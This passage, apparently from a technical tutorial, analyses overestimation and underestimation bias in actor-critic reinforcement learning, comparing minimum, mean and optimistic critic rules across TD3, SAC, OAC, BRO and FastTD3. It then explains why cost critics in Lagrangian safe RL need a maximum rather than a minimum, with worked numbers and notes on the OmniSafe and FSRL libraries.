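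The same caution hurts an online agent more, because it can find out which action is better by trying both. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't do this, so a larger penalty is usually justified. Che describes a 2021 theorem that supports this for tasks with a certain linear structure. It shows that a pessimistic algorithm can learn to do about as well as a given policy if the data cover what that policy does, with a possible loss inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. The data don't need to cover every other policy, which would be unrealistic for most large tasks.

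Pessimism can't supply missing information. If no record shows the route to a reward, no method can reliably find it. Pessimism also doesn't help when records are plentiful but misleading. Che's example is a dataset in which a cleaning robot sits on a shelf it could never reach in operation.

The twin-critic minimum is a simple version of the penalty in which U is half the gap between the critics. How well it works depends on whether the critics disagree about unfamiliar actions. Two similar networks may extrapolate in the same way, and Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that a shared pessimistic target can turn the penalty into a bonus. On a fixed dataset, more critics with separate targets are therefore a better starting point than a large β on two nearly identical critics.

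Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't rely on disagreement. Each update minimises the usual squared error plus a term that lowers the critic's predictions for actions from a chosen distribution:

α E[Q(s,a)] + ½ E[(Q(s,a) − y)²].

The actions in the left term come from the chosen distribution, and those in the right term come from the dataset. If the critic is a table and the minimisation is exact, each prediction ends up below its target by α times the action's probability under the chosen distribution, divided by its frequency in the data. For example, if two actions make up 99 percent and 1 percent of the records, α = 1, and the chosen distribution picks each half the time, the prediction for the common action drops by about 0.5 and the prediction for the rare one by 50. Che counts the algorithm among the best for fixed datasets, but cautions that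 it doesn't meet the theory's requirement to keep the lowered estimates within a range that probably contains the true value. The penalty can therefore be far too large.

### Which way to move β

A developer should start from the measured bias and then check that a change in β also improves returns, because unbiased critics don't guarantee the best policy.

| Observation | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Predictions are above the returns in most seeds | Raise β, take the minimum over a larger subset, or drop more quantiles |
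| Predictions are below the returns, and the difference persists or grows | Lower β |
| The bias is positive early in training and negative later | Lower β over time, at a rate that follows the measurements |
| The average bias is near zero but varies widely between states | Leave β alone and add critics |
| Predictions are too high but the critics almost agree | Make the critics more independent before raising β |
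| The dataset is fixed and the actor prefers actions with few records | Raise β, or use a penalty based on how well the data cover each action |

Raising β is a poor way to correct overestimation when the critics almost agree, because β multiplies a measure of their disagreement, which is then close to zero. If the true value is 40 and the critics predict 52 and 48, β would have to be 5 to correct the estimate. The same β would lower the estimate far too much in states where the critics disagree more.

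With a fixed dataset, the developer often can't run the policy to measure the critics' bias. Low value estimates alone don't show that β is too high, since the penalty is supposed to lower the value of actions that the dataset covers poorly. The actions the policy selects, and how often they occur in the data, are more informative.

Small changes in β can have large effects. For the robot that never falls, with independent errors and σ = 0.1, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the settled value from 94.4 to 97.2. With TD3's usual settings and a discount factor of 0.99, half of that rise takes about 28,000 time steps, even if the critics fit every new target immediately. This is because the target networks move slowly and each update passes on only one step's worth of the change. A developer who judges a new β after a few thousand steps is still mostly seeing the effect of the old one.

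## When underestimation hurts, and whether to keep the minimum

Lowering β is worthwhile only if underestimation does some harm. Fujimoto and colleagues argued that it does little, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. They also expected policy updates to be safer because the minimum favors states with low-variance value estimates. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also calls underestimation usually less dangerous, because it may slow the policy's improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the actor toward high values that don't exist.

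This defence explains how errors spread but not how the agent corrects them. An agent that keeps choosing an overrated action soon collects returns that contradict the estimate, but it collects no such evidence about an action it avoids.

### A better action that stays underrated

Suppose the walking robot can take a short step worth 50 or a long step worth 60. It has taken the short step thousands of times, and both critics predict 50 for it. The replay buffer contains no long step from this state, so the critics extrapolate from other states and predict 64 and 46. The mean of these predictions, 55, is above the short step's 50, but the minimum, 46, is below it. An actor that maximises the minimum, as SAC's does, therefore takes the short step again. This adds no data about the long step to the buffer, so the robot keeps getting 10 less than it could.

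Now suppose the long step is worth only 40, and the critics predict 64 and 56. The minimum is 56, so the robot tries the long step. The poor result enters the buffer and both predictions fall. A few trials correct this overestimate, whereas the underestimate can last for the rest of training.

The way an algorithm combines its critics' predictions determines how often it makes each mistake. Suppose both critics predict the short step's value exactly, but their predictions for the long step have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the probability that the robot prefers the long step.

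| Estimate used | Long step worth 60 | Long step worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 48% | 10% |
| One critic | 69% | 31% |
| Mean | 76% | 24% |
| Maximum | 90% | 52% |

An agent that uses the minimum of the two critics rejects the better step more than half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time with the mean. However, using the minimum means it seldom accepts the worse step. An agent that can test its choices should tolerate accepting the worse step more often, since each such mistake leads to only a few poor trials.

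An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct either mistake. By these numbers, the minimum then outperforms the mean only if fewer than about a third of unfamiliar actions are improvements. That is plausible for data recorded by skilled drivers, because most departures from skilled driving are worse. The calculation also assumes the critics' errors average zero, but an actor that searches a continuous range of actions for high predictions finds mostly positive errors, which strengthens the case for the minimum.

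The difference in value that the minimum hides can be very small. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 for each short step and 0.6 for each long one, with a discount factor of 0.99. Taking only short steps is worth 50, and taking one long step followed by short ones is worth 0.6 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.1. Suppose also that both critics value the short step at 50. If their predictions for the long step average 50.1 but differ by more than 0.2, the minimum ranks it below the short step, even though taking only long steps would be worth 60.

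In TD3, the actor is trained on Q₁ alone, so the minimum affects it only through the critics' targets, which apply the minimum at the next state. If an action leads to an unfamiliar state, its target uses the lower of two poor predictions for that state. The actor then tends to avoid the action, so the replay buffer gains little data about the state.

Exploration noise helps only with actions near the one the actor chooses. With TD3's standard deviation of 0.1, the noise raises the cart's force by 0.3 or more about once in 740 steps. It raises the force by 0.5 or more about once in 3.5 million steps, and the original training runs lasted one million steps.

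The convergence proof for clipped double Q-learning doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that stops trying the long step violates that assumption. Its estimates can then settle on wrong values, with zero training loss on the stored actions, while a better policy remains undiscovered.

### Exploring with an upper bound

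Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, named this problem pessimistic underexploration and found evidence of it on Ant. SAC's actor outputs a normal distribution over actions. If the critics' lower bound has a false peak, the actor centres the distribution on the peak and narrows it, because the actions on either side look worse. The agent then rarely samples the distant actions that would reveal the error. SAC's entropy bonus keeps the distribution from collapsing completely, but it doesn't direct exploration toward those actions.

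They identified a second inefficiency. The actor samples actions from a normal distribution, so it explores equally on both sides of its mean. The mean reached its current position in small steps, so the buffer already covers the side it came from, and about half of the exploration repeats what earlier policies did.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), uses one policy to collect data and trains another. The critics and the trained actor still rely on a lower bound, but the exploring policy follows an upper one:

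Q_upper = mean + β_UB × half the gap between the critics.

For predictions of 52 and 48, a β_UB of 1 gives an upper bound of 52, the larger of the two. OAC computes the slope of this bound at the actor's mean action and shifts the mean of the exploring distribution in the direction that increases the bound, leaving the distribution's width unchanged. A limit δ on the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, determines the size of the shift. With one action dimension, the shift is √(2δ) times the policy's standard deviation, so a δ of 0.5 moves the mean by one standard deviation. The limit makes the agent less likely to take a disastrous action that ends the episode.

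In the two-step example, the upper bound for the long step is 64, so the robot tries it. Both predictions then move toward 60. Once the lower one passes 50, the trained actor also chooses the long step. With continuous actions, OAC can make this switch only gradually, and only if the upper bound rises along the way.

OAC's largest measured gain over SAC was on Humanoid. With four training steps per iteration, OAC reached an average return of 5,033 and SAC reached 4,586, with 90 percent confidence intervals of ±147 and ±117. OAC also used a slightly different target update rate, so exploration may not explain the whole difference. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and equally well on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah runs varied too much to support a conclusion.

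Ciosek and colleagues then tested the upper bound separately by keeping the shifted exploration but making it follow the lower bound. Returns fell much more on Humanoid than on the other tasks, which showed a small loss or none. This supports the idea that pessimism can hold back exploration, though mainly on one task.

OAC improves the data without changing the targets, so its critics can still underestimate values. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early account of GPL, instead adds optimism to the actor's objective. It lowers β there but reduces this shift to zero during training, so the final objective isn't optimistic.

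### Sixty-four versions of SAC

A more radical option is to drop the minimum and control overestimation through the design of the networks. Nauman and colleagues tested this in their comparison of 64 SAC designs. Each design combines one option from each of three groups:

- For the critics' values: the minimum, TOP, GPL or none of these.
- For the critic network: layer normalization, spectral normalization (which limits how steeply a layer's output can change), weight decay (which keeps the weights small) or none.
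- For keeping the networks able to learn: periodic resets of all their weights, a different activation function, a different optimiser or none.

They trained every design with ten seeds at replay ratios of 2 and 16. Seven of the 14 tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, mostly locomotion, and seven from MetaWorld, where a robot arm manipulates objects. Each critic method appears in 16 designs, so its result depends less on the other design choices than if it had been tested in a single algorithm.

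Designs without any critic method did best on both benchmarks, especially when they included one of the other techniques. Adding a critic method to such a design generally lowered returns, except for TOP on the DeepMind tasks. Layer and spectral normalization also reduced overestimation more effectively than the methods designed for that purpose. On both benchmarks, overestimation still correlated more strongly with low returns than any other metric in the study did, except on the especially difficult simulated dog tasks.

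The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. Nauman and colleagues conclude that the minimum is effective for locomotion in the DeepMind suite but significantly worsens performance on MetaWorld. Even within the DeepMind suite, the minimum hurt performance on quadruped-run and hopper-hop. Other techniques removed the harm on quadruped-run, but neither resets nor layer normalization did so on hopper-hop. On the dog tasks, the choice of critic method made little difference once a design had both layer normalization and resets.

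Layer normalization isn't a universal replacement either. It was essential on the dog tasks but did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked better. Layer normalization may therefore not help a robot arm even if it helped a walking robot.

All these results come from SAC agents that receive measurements such as joint angles. In a small test with camera images and three seeds per task, layer normalization raised the return on hopper-hop from 75 to 116 but lowered it on cheetah-run from 727 to 680 and on acrobot-swingup from 173 to 88.

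### Averaging two critics in BRO

Layer normalization counters overestimation by limiting the size of predictions. Rescaling a layer's n activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 gives their vector a length of √n for any input. If the output layer's weights have length w, the prediction can't exceed w√n in size, apart from a constant and any learned rescaling. For 256 units and w = 1, the limit is 16. An ordinary network has no such limit when it extrapolates to an unfamiliar action. However, the limit rises as the weights grow, so normalized critics can still overestimate, as they did in Bu and colleagues' Walker2d trial.

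*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, a version of SAC with about 5 million critic parameters, roughly seven times the usual number. BRO regularizes its networks with layer normalization, weight decay and resets, and trains at a replay ratio of 10. The critic targets and the actor's objective both use the mean of two critics, where SAC uses the minimum. A separate actor explores using an upper bound on the value, as in OAC.

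To find out which parts mattered, they removed or reversed each one separately on ten tasks from the DeepMind suite and MetaWorld, with ten seeds per task. Putting the minimum back was one of the three most damaging changes, along with shrinking the critic to standard size and cutting the replay ratio to 1. Optimistic exploration had a smaller effect, improving performance by about 10 percent. Both averaging and optimistic exploration helped most early in training and with smaller critics.

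BRO also provides a warning about averaging critics without normalization. On the dog tasks, Nauman and colleagues compared its network with a plain one and a spectrally normalized one, while keeping the rest of the algorithm. The averages were as follows:

| Critic network | Final return | Mean Q-value during training |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's, with layer normalization | 764 | 58 |
| With spectral normalization | 74 | 154 |
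| Plain | 167 | 120,000 |

The plain network's predictions were hundreds of times larger than the returns could justify. Resets and weight decay evidently didn't prevent this. The experiment shows that a developer shouldn't copy BRO's average without also using its network, but it doesn't show whether taking the minimum would have prevented the overestimation.

### Small actors

The actor has to run on the robot, so a developer may want to keep it small while using large critics in the simulator. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, studied how a smaller actor affects SAC. They reduced the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 128, 32 or 8, and left the critics unchanged. The smallest actor had 1 percent of the usual parameters. Returns on the DeepMind tasks fell as the actor shrank.

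Part of the loss in returns came from the data the smaller actors collected, so their lack of capacity can't explain all of it. When a full-size actor learned from a smaller actor's data, its returns were lower the smaller that actor was. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-size actor's data.

Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the poor data largely to underestimation and a lack of variety in the actions. Replacing the minimum with the mean or maximum of the two critics, in both the targets and the actor's loss, substantially raised the returns of small actors on several tasks. On hopper-hop, some small actors did better than the full-size actor trained with the minimum. The mean also helped a full-size actor that received only a third of its usual inputs.

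The evidence that the critics underestimated values is weaker than the evidence that the change helped. Mastikhina and colleagues compared the small actors' average Q-values with those of the full-size actor on the same validation data. But a small actor's policy gets lower returns, so even an accurate critic would predict lower values for it. Establishing a bias would require comparing each policy's Q-values with its actual returns.

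They also tested other remedies. Layer normalization, spectral normalization, weight decay and resets often raised the Q-values but did little to improve returns. So for small actors, these remedies were no substitute for a less pessimistic rule, and raising the value estimates wasn't enough by itself. Optimism may have helped mainly by changing which actions the agent tried. The main results cover one algorithm on one benchmark, without retuning for each actor size.

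### FastTD3 before and after layer normalization

The strongest recent evidence on TD3 itself comes from work on humanoid robots. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained TD3 with hundreds or thousands of parallel simulations and batches of 32,768 steps. One of them, Michal Nauman, also led the work on BRO and the comparison of 64 designs. FastTD3's critics had no layer normalization. Across a range of tasks, taking the minimum of their estimates generally worked better than taking the average. The researchers ran each setting three times, and they recommend tuning the choice for each task.

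In that version, layer normalization slowed training without a significant gain. Seo and colleagues suggest that the variety of data from parallel simulations already kept training stable.

Seven months later, much of the same team got a different result with a network that used layer normalization. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained robots to control all their joints on rough terrain and recover from pushes. They found that layer normalization helped in these high-dimensional tasks. With it, averaging the critics' estimates worked better than taking their minimum in both FastTD3 and FastSAC, the corresponding version of SAC. The recipe trained walking policies in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

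The two results are consistent if normalization determines which rule works better, but they don't prove that it does, because the robots, tasks and other settings also changed. A single experiment that varied both normalization and the rule for combining critics would separate their effects. The published curves for the average cover only FastSAC on one walking task, which is a narrow basis for choosing a default.

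The walking tasks used a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.99. A constant shortfall adds up to 32 times its size at 0.97 and 99 times at 0.99. The minimum should therefore have caused less underestimation than usual, yet the average still did better.

### What other current algorithms do

Recent algorithms often limit the critics' predictions by restricting what the critics can output. A categorical critic divides the range of possible values into fixed bins and predicts a probability for each. Its estimate is the average of the bin values weighted by these probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest bin. FastTD3 uses such a critic, with the lowest and highest values set as hyperparameters. The estimate can't diverge, but it can still be biased within that range, which may be why FastTD3 benefited from the minimum before it had layer normalization.

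SimbaV2 constrains the network further. It rescales features and weights to unit length, normalises rewards and predicts values with a categorical critic (*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). These measures address the scale and stability of training, which the minimum affects only indirectly.

*QF3* (2026) replaces the actor in FastTD3 but keeps the training loop and the two distributional critics from the humanoid software. Having two critics doesn't mean the code takes their minimum, since Seo and colleagues also trained two and averaged them. A developer who reuses such code should check the target formula to see how it combines the critics.

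The original minimum also remains in use, for example in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*.

*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), a successor of TD3 for fixed datasets, separates pessimism in the critics' targets from pessimism in the actor's objective. It trains four categorical critics and uses their mean in the targets, but the actor maximises their minimum. The actor's loss also pulls its actions toward those in the data, so the targets seldom depend on a completely unfamiliar action. When the trained policy runs, it draws 32 candidate actions, improves them by following the gradient of the minimum, and takes the one with the highest minimum.

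Tarasov and Katzschmann found this combination by trying about 600 configurations on six tasks. The search allowed two or four critics, with the minimum, mean or maximum in the targets. On ten categories of tasks, the final algorithm averaged 74.8 points, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. That gain comes from the whole design. Their test of the minimum in the targets also reduced the critics from four to two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum.

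The table compares the rules. "Lower bound" and "upper bound" refer to the critics' mean minus or plus a multiple of their disagreement.

| Algorithm | Targets | Actor's objective | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Minimum | Q₁ | Random noise |
| SAC | Minimum | Minimum | The actor's own randomness |
| OAC | Minimum | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| BRO | Mean | Mean | Upper bound, with a separate actor |
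| ReBRAC-v2 | Mean of four | Minimum of four | None, since the data are fixed |

### Where the minimum still helps

The case for using the minimum is clearest when critics are small and lack normalization, as TD3's ablations on Ant showed. FastTD3 reported a similar result in 2025 with much larger batches and different robots.

The CGPO algorithm also depends on careful value estimates. Its actor uses diffusion, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, guided by the critic. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) reports that learning on Ant got worse when either the double-Q component or the truncation of high quantiles was removed. The same critic also decides how much weight each action receives in training, so an error in its values can affect the actor in two ways.

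The case for the minimum is stronger at a high replay ratio if the network has no other protection against overestimation. On Ant at 20 updates per step, Chen and colleagues got better results from the minimum of a random pair of critics than from the average of all ten, although the two-critic minimum in ordinary SAC wasn't enough. Averaging can work at ten updates per step, as it does in BRO, but BRO relies on normalization, weight decay and resets.

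The minimum may also help on tasks where a fall ends the episode. In the 2018 ablations, it helped on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, which end when the robot reaches a failure state, but not on HalfCheetah, which has no such ending. If the agent overrates one movement, a walking robot can fall, and the agent then loses both the rewards and the data from the rest of the episode. But four tasks are too few to separate this explanation from the other differences between the robots. The later humanoid tasks also ended when the torso touched the ground, and there, with layer normalization, the average did better than the minimum. Early termination is therefore a reason to test the minimum, but not enough reason to choose it.

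The case for pessimism is stronger when an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jelley, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ordinary off-policy algorithm usually fails if it treats the dataset as its replay buffer, because no new trials correct its overestimates. Algorithms such as SAC-N and EDAC therefore take the minimum over an ensemble of critics. Jelley and colleagues show that training the critics on recorded returns first makes learning faster and more stable. But they found that extra pessimism could still help when data were limited, because even accurate returns for recorded actions don't show how good the other actions are.

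### Choosing between the minimum and the mean

The minimum is the better starting point for a standard TD3 or SAC program with small, unnormalized critics. The evidence for it is especially strong when the program also uses a high replay ratio or trains a robot like Ant. A developer who measures persistent underestimation in such a program can lower β in steps, since removing the minimum would also remove the main protection against overestimation.

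For locomotion tasks with layer-normalized critics, BRO and the later humanoid experiments suggest that the mean of the two critics is worth trying from the start. For manipulation, the MetaWorld results also support dropping the minimum, but with spectral normalization or resets rather than relying on layer normalization. A small actor is another reason to try the mean, even if normalization alone brings no improvement.

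On a fixed dataset, at least one part of the algorithm should keep the minimum or another form of pessimism. ReBRAC-v2 supports keeping it in the actor's objective while averaging the critics in the targets, provided that the actor is also strongly regularized toward the recorded actions. Without that regularization, the evidence favours pessimistic targets as well.

SAC uses the minimum of its two critics in both the targets and the actor's objective, and the two uses need separate tests. A small underestimate in the targets accumulates through bootstrapping, while the minimum in the actor's objective changes which action the robot takes now but doesn't accumulate error in the same way. A developer who replaces both minimums with means at once won't know which change caused a gain or a failure. If returns improve only when the actor's objective changes, optimistic exploration may give the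 same benefit while the targets keep the minimum.

The consequences of a failed trial also matter. The argument for accepting some overestimation depends on the agent being able to try an overrated action, observe the poor result and correct the critics. This takes a few seconds of computing in a simulator, but on a physical robot the trial may break a leg. A reward critic accounts for that damage only if the reward penalizes it.

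## Cost critics: why the minimum becomes a maximum

A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot damages itself, but has to choose the penalty before knowing how it will change the robot's behavior. If the penalty is too small, the robot will keep damaging itself, and a penalty that is too large may teach it not to walk at all. In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment instead returns a separate reward r and nonnegative cost c at every step, and the developer sets a limit on the total cost.

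### A budget and a price

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to drive to a series of goals, and every step it spends inside a marked hazard costs 1. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected cumulative cost, the problem is

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget (unrelated to the update delay d in TD3). A budget of 25 allows the robot an average of 25 steps in hazards per episode. Since the limit applies to the average, a single episode may cost 60 if others cost less.

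A common approach converts the limit into a price. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[ Q_r(s,a) − λ (Q_c(s,a) − d) ].

Q_r is the reward value from the earlier sections. Q_c is the discounted future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The cost critic learns to predict Q_c by bootstrapping, with the cost c in place of the reward r. The actor in effect maximizes Q_r − λQ_c, because the budget d is the same for every action and doesn't change which one is best. The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much cost counts against reward. At λ = 2, an action with one more unit of cost needs at least 2 more units of reward to score as high.

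The algorithm also learns λ. If Ĵ_C is its current estimate of the policy's cost and η a step size, the update is

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (Ĵ_C − d) ).

The price rises while the estimated cost is over budget and falls while it is under. At λ = 0 the actor ignores cost.

Under this rule, λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the budget. By then λ is often higher than necessary, so the cost drops well below the budget before λ comes down. The PID Lagrangian method (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces these swings by setting λ to a weighted sum of the current excess over the budget, the accumulated excess and the latest increase in cost. With the default weights in the software package FSRL (0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1), an excess of 5, an accumulated excess of 105 and an increase of 3 give λ = 0.60. If the cost then stays the same, the third term becomes zero and λ falls to 0.31 at the next update,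 although the robot is still over budget.

A budget usually refers to the plain sum of costs over an episode, while the critic predicts a discounted sum, so the two can be on different scales. A total of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which has a discounted value of only 2.5 at γ = 0.99. A program that compared the critic's prediction directly with 25 would let the robot accumulate about ten times its budgeted cost. One algorithm in FSRL takes the maximum episode length as a parameter to compute the right threshold for its cost critic. In the examples below, both numbers are on the same scale unless otherwise noted.

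### The bias changes sign

An actor that seeks high predicted reward finds actions whose reward the critic overrates. Once λ is above zero, the actor also seeks low predicted cost, so it finds actions whose cost the critic underrates. For a list of actions and errors ε that average zero,

E[ min (Q_c(s′,a′) + ε) ] ≤ min Q_c(s′,a′).

This is Q-learning's maximization bias with the sign reversed.

The cart at rest on its mark shows how the bias depends on λ. Suppose the reward critic has learned the correct curve, −a², and the true cost is the same for every force. The cost critic adds an error of ka, where k is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The actor then maximizes

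−a² − λka,

which peaks at a = −λk/2. The cost critic's error at that force is −λk²/2, or −0.125λ. The prediction is correct at λ = 0, too low by 0.125 at λ = 1 and too low by 0.5 at λ = 4. A policy that exceeds its budget drives λ up, which makes the actor more sensitive to the cost critic's errors at the moment when accurate costs matter most.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts Fujimoto and colleagues' argument for deterministic policy gradients by reversing its inequalities. If the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of the truly improved policy, then it underestimates or matches the cost of the policy the actor learns. The argument has the same gap as the original, since it doesn't cover a critic that starts out too high everywhere. It also assumes an actor that only reduces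 cost, whereas a Lagrangian actor also follows the reward gradient, so its step differs from the one in the proof.

The remedy follows from a change of sign. A cost of c is a reward of −c, so TD3 would train two critics on the negated cost and take the smaller prediction:

min(−Q_c1, −Q_c2) = −max(Q_c1, Q_c2).

The cautious target for cost therefore uses the larger prediction. The two targets are

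y_r = r + γ min( Q_r1′(s′,ã), Q_r2′(s′,ã) )

y_c = c + γ max( Q_c1′(s′,ã), Q_c2′(s′,ã) ).

The reward and cost targets use the same next action ã, including the smoothing noise. In SAC, the entropy term belongs only in the reward target. Adding it to the cost target would produce a number that no longer measures cost, so the algorithm couldn't sensibly compare it with a budget.

The easiest way to write a cost critic is to copy the reward critic's code and replace r with c. This keeps the minimum, which makes the bias worse because the actor has already selected an action whose cost is probably underestimated, and the minimum then takes the lower of two estimates of that cost. The table uses the error sizes from the earlier example of net bias with the sign reversed, so both cost critics underestimate the cost of the actor's choice by 1 on average, and their errors have a standard deviation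 of 4. Each entry is the average error of the next-state cost in a single target.

| Rule in the cost target | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| Mean | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | +0.6 | −0.3 |

Taking the maximum of the two critics overestimates the cost when they disagree a lot and still underestimates it somewhat when they nearly agree. Taking the minimum is the worst choice in both cases.

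### One multiplier update in numbers

Suppose the budget is 25 and the policy's true cost is 26, slightly too high. The two cost critics predict 22 and 28, λ is 1, and the step size η is 0.1. Suppose also that the algorithm takes its cost estimate from these critics. The minimum gives

λ = 1 + 0.1 × (22 − 25) = 0.7,

and the maximum gives

λ = 1 + 0.1 × (28 − 25) = 1.3.

The true cost would have raised λ to 1.1, but using the minimum lowers the weight on cost even though the robot is already over budget. If the estimates didn't change, λ would reach zero after four updates, and the actor's objective would no longer penalize hazards.

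The maximum moves λ in the right direction but three times as far as it should. It would also raise λ to 1.3 if the true cost were 24, when λ should fall to 0.9. A robot within its budget would then give up reward for no benefit. The mean of the two predictions is 25, so it would leave λ at 1. That is too low in the original example, but closer to the correct value than the result from either the minimum or the maximum.

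The same choice affects the critics' training. If the robot takes a step without cost and the target critics predict 22 and 28 for the next state, the cost target after discounting is 21.78 with the minimum and 27.72 with the maximum. Bootstrapping then passes the difference back to earlier states.

### Comparing an estimate with a fixed number

Adding 5 to every prediction of a reward critic doesn't change the actor's choices, but if a cost critic subtracts 5 from every prediction, a policy that costs 29 appears to cost 24 and passes a limit of 25. Wu and colleagues use this difference to explain why cost errors do more damage. Reward estimates can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, as long as they rank the actions correctly. The multiplier update, however, compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. For a fixed policy, the value of λ that solves the Lagrangian problem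 is zero if the estimated cost is below the limit and infinite if it is above. A tiny error can therefore switch λ between zero and infinity if it moves the estimate across the limit.

Errors matter less when the cost is far from the budget. If the true cost is 10 and the critic predicts 5, λ falls in either case because both values are below the budget. But whenever cost and reward conflict, the multiplier pushes the policy's cost toward the budget, because it lowers the penalty on cost below the limit and raises it above. Well-run training therefore spends much of its time near the budget, where small errors can change whether λ rises or falls.

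Even small errors can accumulate into a bias that is large relative to the budget. Suppose a policy has a safety cost of 0.025 per step, which exactly meets a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps and has a discounted value of 2.5. Suppose also that the cost critics' errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01. By the earlier formula, taking the maximum adds 0.0056 to each next-state estimate. In a task that never ends, this builds up to 0.56, so the critics settle near 3.1. That is equivalent to a cost of 31 per 1,000 steps, whereas taking the minimum would give 19.

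Correct ranking isn't quite enough for the reward critic either, because a Lagrangian actor weighs reward against cost. Suppose λ is 1, a fast route has a reward of 60 and a cost of 12, and a slow route has a reward of 55 and a cost of 8. The fast route is better by 48 to 47. If the reward critic predicts 58 and 55, it still ranks the rewards correctly, but the actor now prefers the slow route by 47 to 46. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how systematic value errors affect the competing terms unequally, causing the actor to overemphasize either reward or cost. The paper found that periodically resetting the critics and the policy reduced the errors and improved learning. It also proposes algorithms whose policy update doesn't maximize Q.

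### What OmniSafe and FSRL do

Two open-source libraries for safe reinforcement learning, OmniSafe and FSRL, avoid part of this problem by leaving the cost critic out of the multiplier update. After a warm-up period, the TD3 version in OmniSafe (2023) updates λ from the measured cost of episodes. FSRL likewise uses the cost recorded in its training statistics. Under either rule, the λ in the worked example would move to about 1.1 whatever the critics predicted. According to FSRL's documentation, Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG may fail with off-policy multiplier updates but perform well when λ is updated from the current policy's measured costs.

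Measured costs are noisy. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the average of ten episodes has a standard error of 6.3, so a policy whose true mean cost is 26 will often appear to be within budget. These errors roughly cancel over many updates, whereas a biased critic pushes λ in the same direction at every update.

The libraries differ in how many cost critics they train. OmniSafe's *Base Off-policy Algorithms* requires exactly two reward critics for TD3, but OmniSafe builds only one cost critic. There is nothing to combine, so the library doesn't make the mistake of taking a minimum, but it also lacks the protection of a maximum. The actor's loss for TD3 is

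( −Q_r + λ Q_c ) / (1 + λ),

where the division keeps the actor's updates from growing with λ. The library's description of this loss defines Q_r as the minimum of the two reward critics, but the code uses the first critic alone, as the original TD3 does.

FSRL's SAC agent builds the same two-network critic for the reward and for every cost. The critic's prediction function returns the smaller of the two values, which is the less cautious estimate for cost. It also returns both values separately, so other code can combine them differently. Developers using FSRL should check which output the cost target and the actor's loss use, and substitute the maximum where necessary. This change needs a separate class or an option for cost critics, because replacing the minimum in the shared class would make the reward critic return the maximum too.

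When λ is based on measured costs, the fixed-threshold argument no longer applies directly to the critic. The actor follows the slope of Q_c, so an error that is the same for every action has no effect on it. If the critic instead understates every difference in cost by half, the actor responds too weakly, the measured cost stays over budget, and λ rises until it is about twice as high as it would otherwise be. The robot eventually meets its budget, but only after a period of violations. If the critic ranks two actions' costs in the wrong order, no value of λ can correct the error, and raising λ makes the actor prefer the more dangerous action more strongly.

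### Measured underestimation

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of SAC, on two example tasks. They estimated the true cost by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. The cost critic's predictions were far too low, and the policies often exceeded their budgets.

Gao, Ding and colleagues found the same direction of bias in two on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. These were PID Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO does not use a penalty weight that is adjusted over the course of training. Each update instead makes the best small change to the policy that is predicted to stay within the budget, or, if the policy is already over budget, a change that reduces cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues estimated the true values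 by averaging the discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several tasks during training.

Episodes that stop too early can't explain this result, because cutting off a rollout lowers the measured cost and so would make a critic appear to overestimate.

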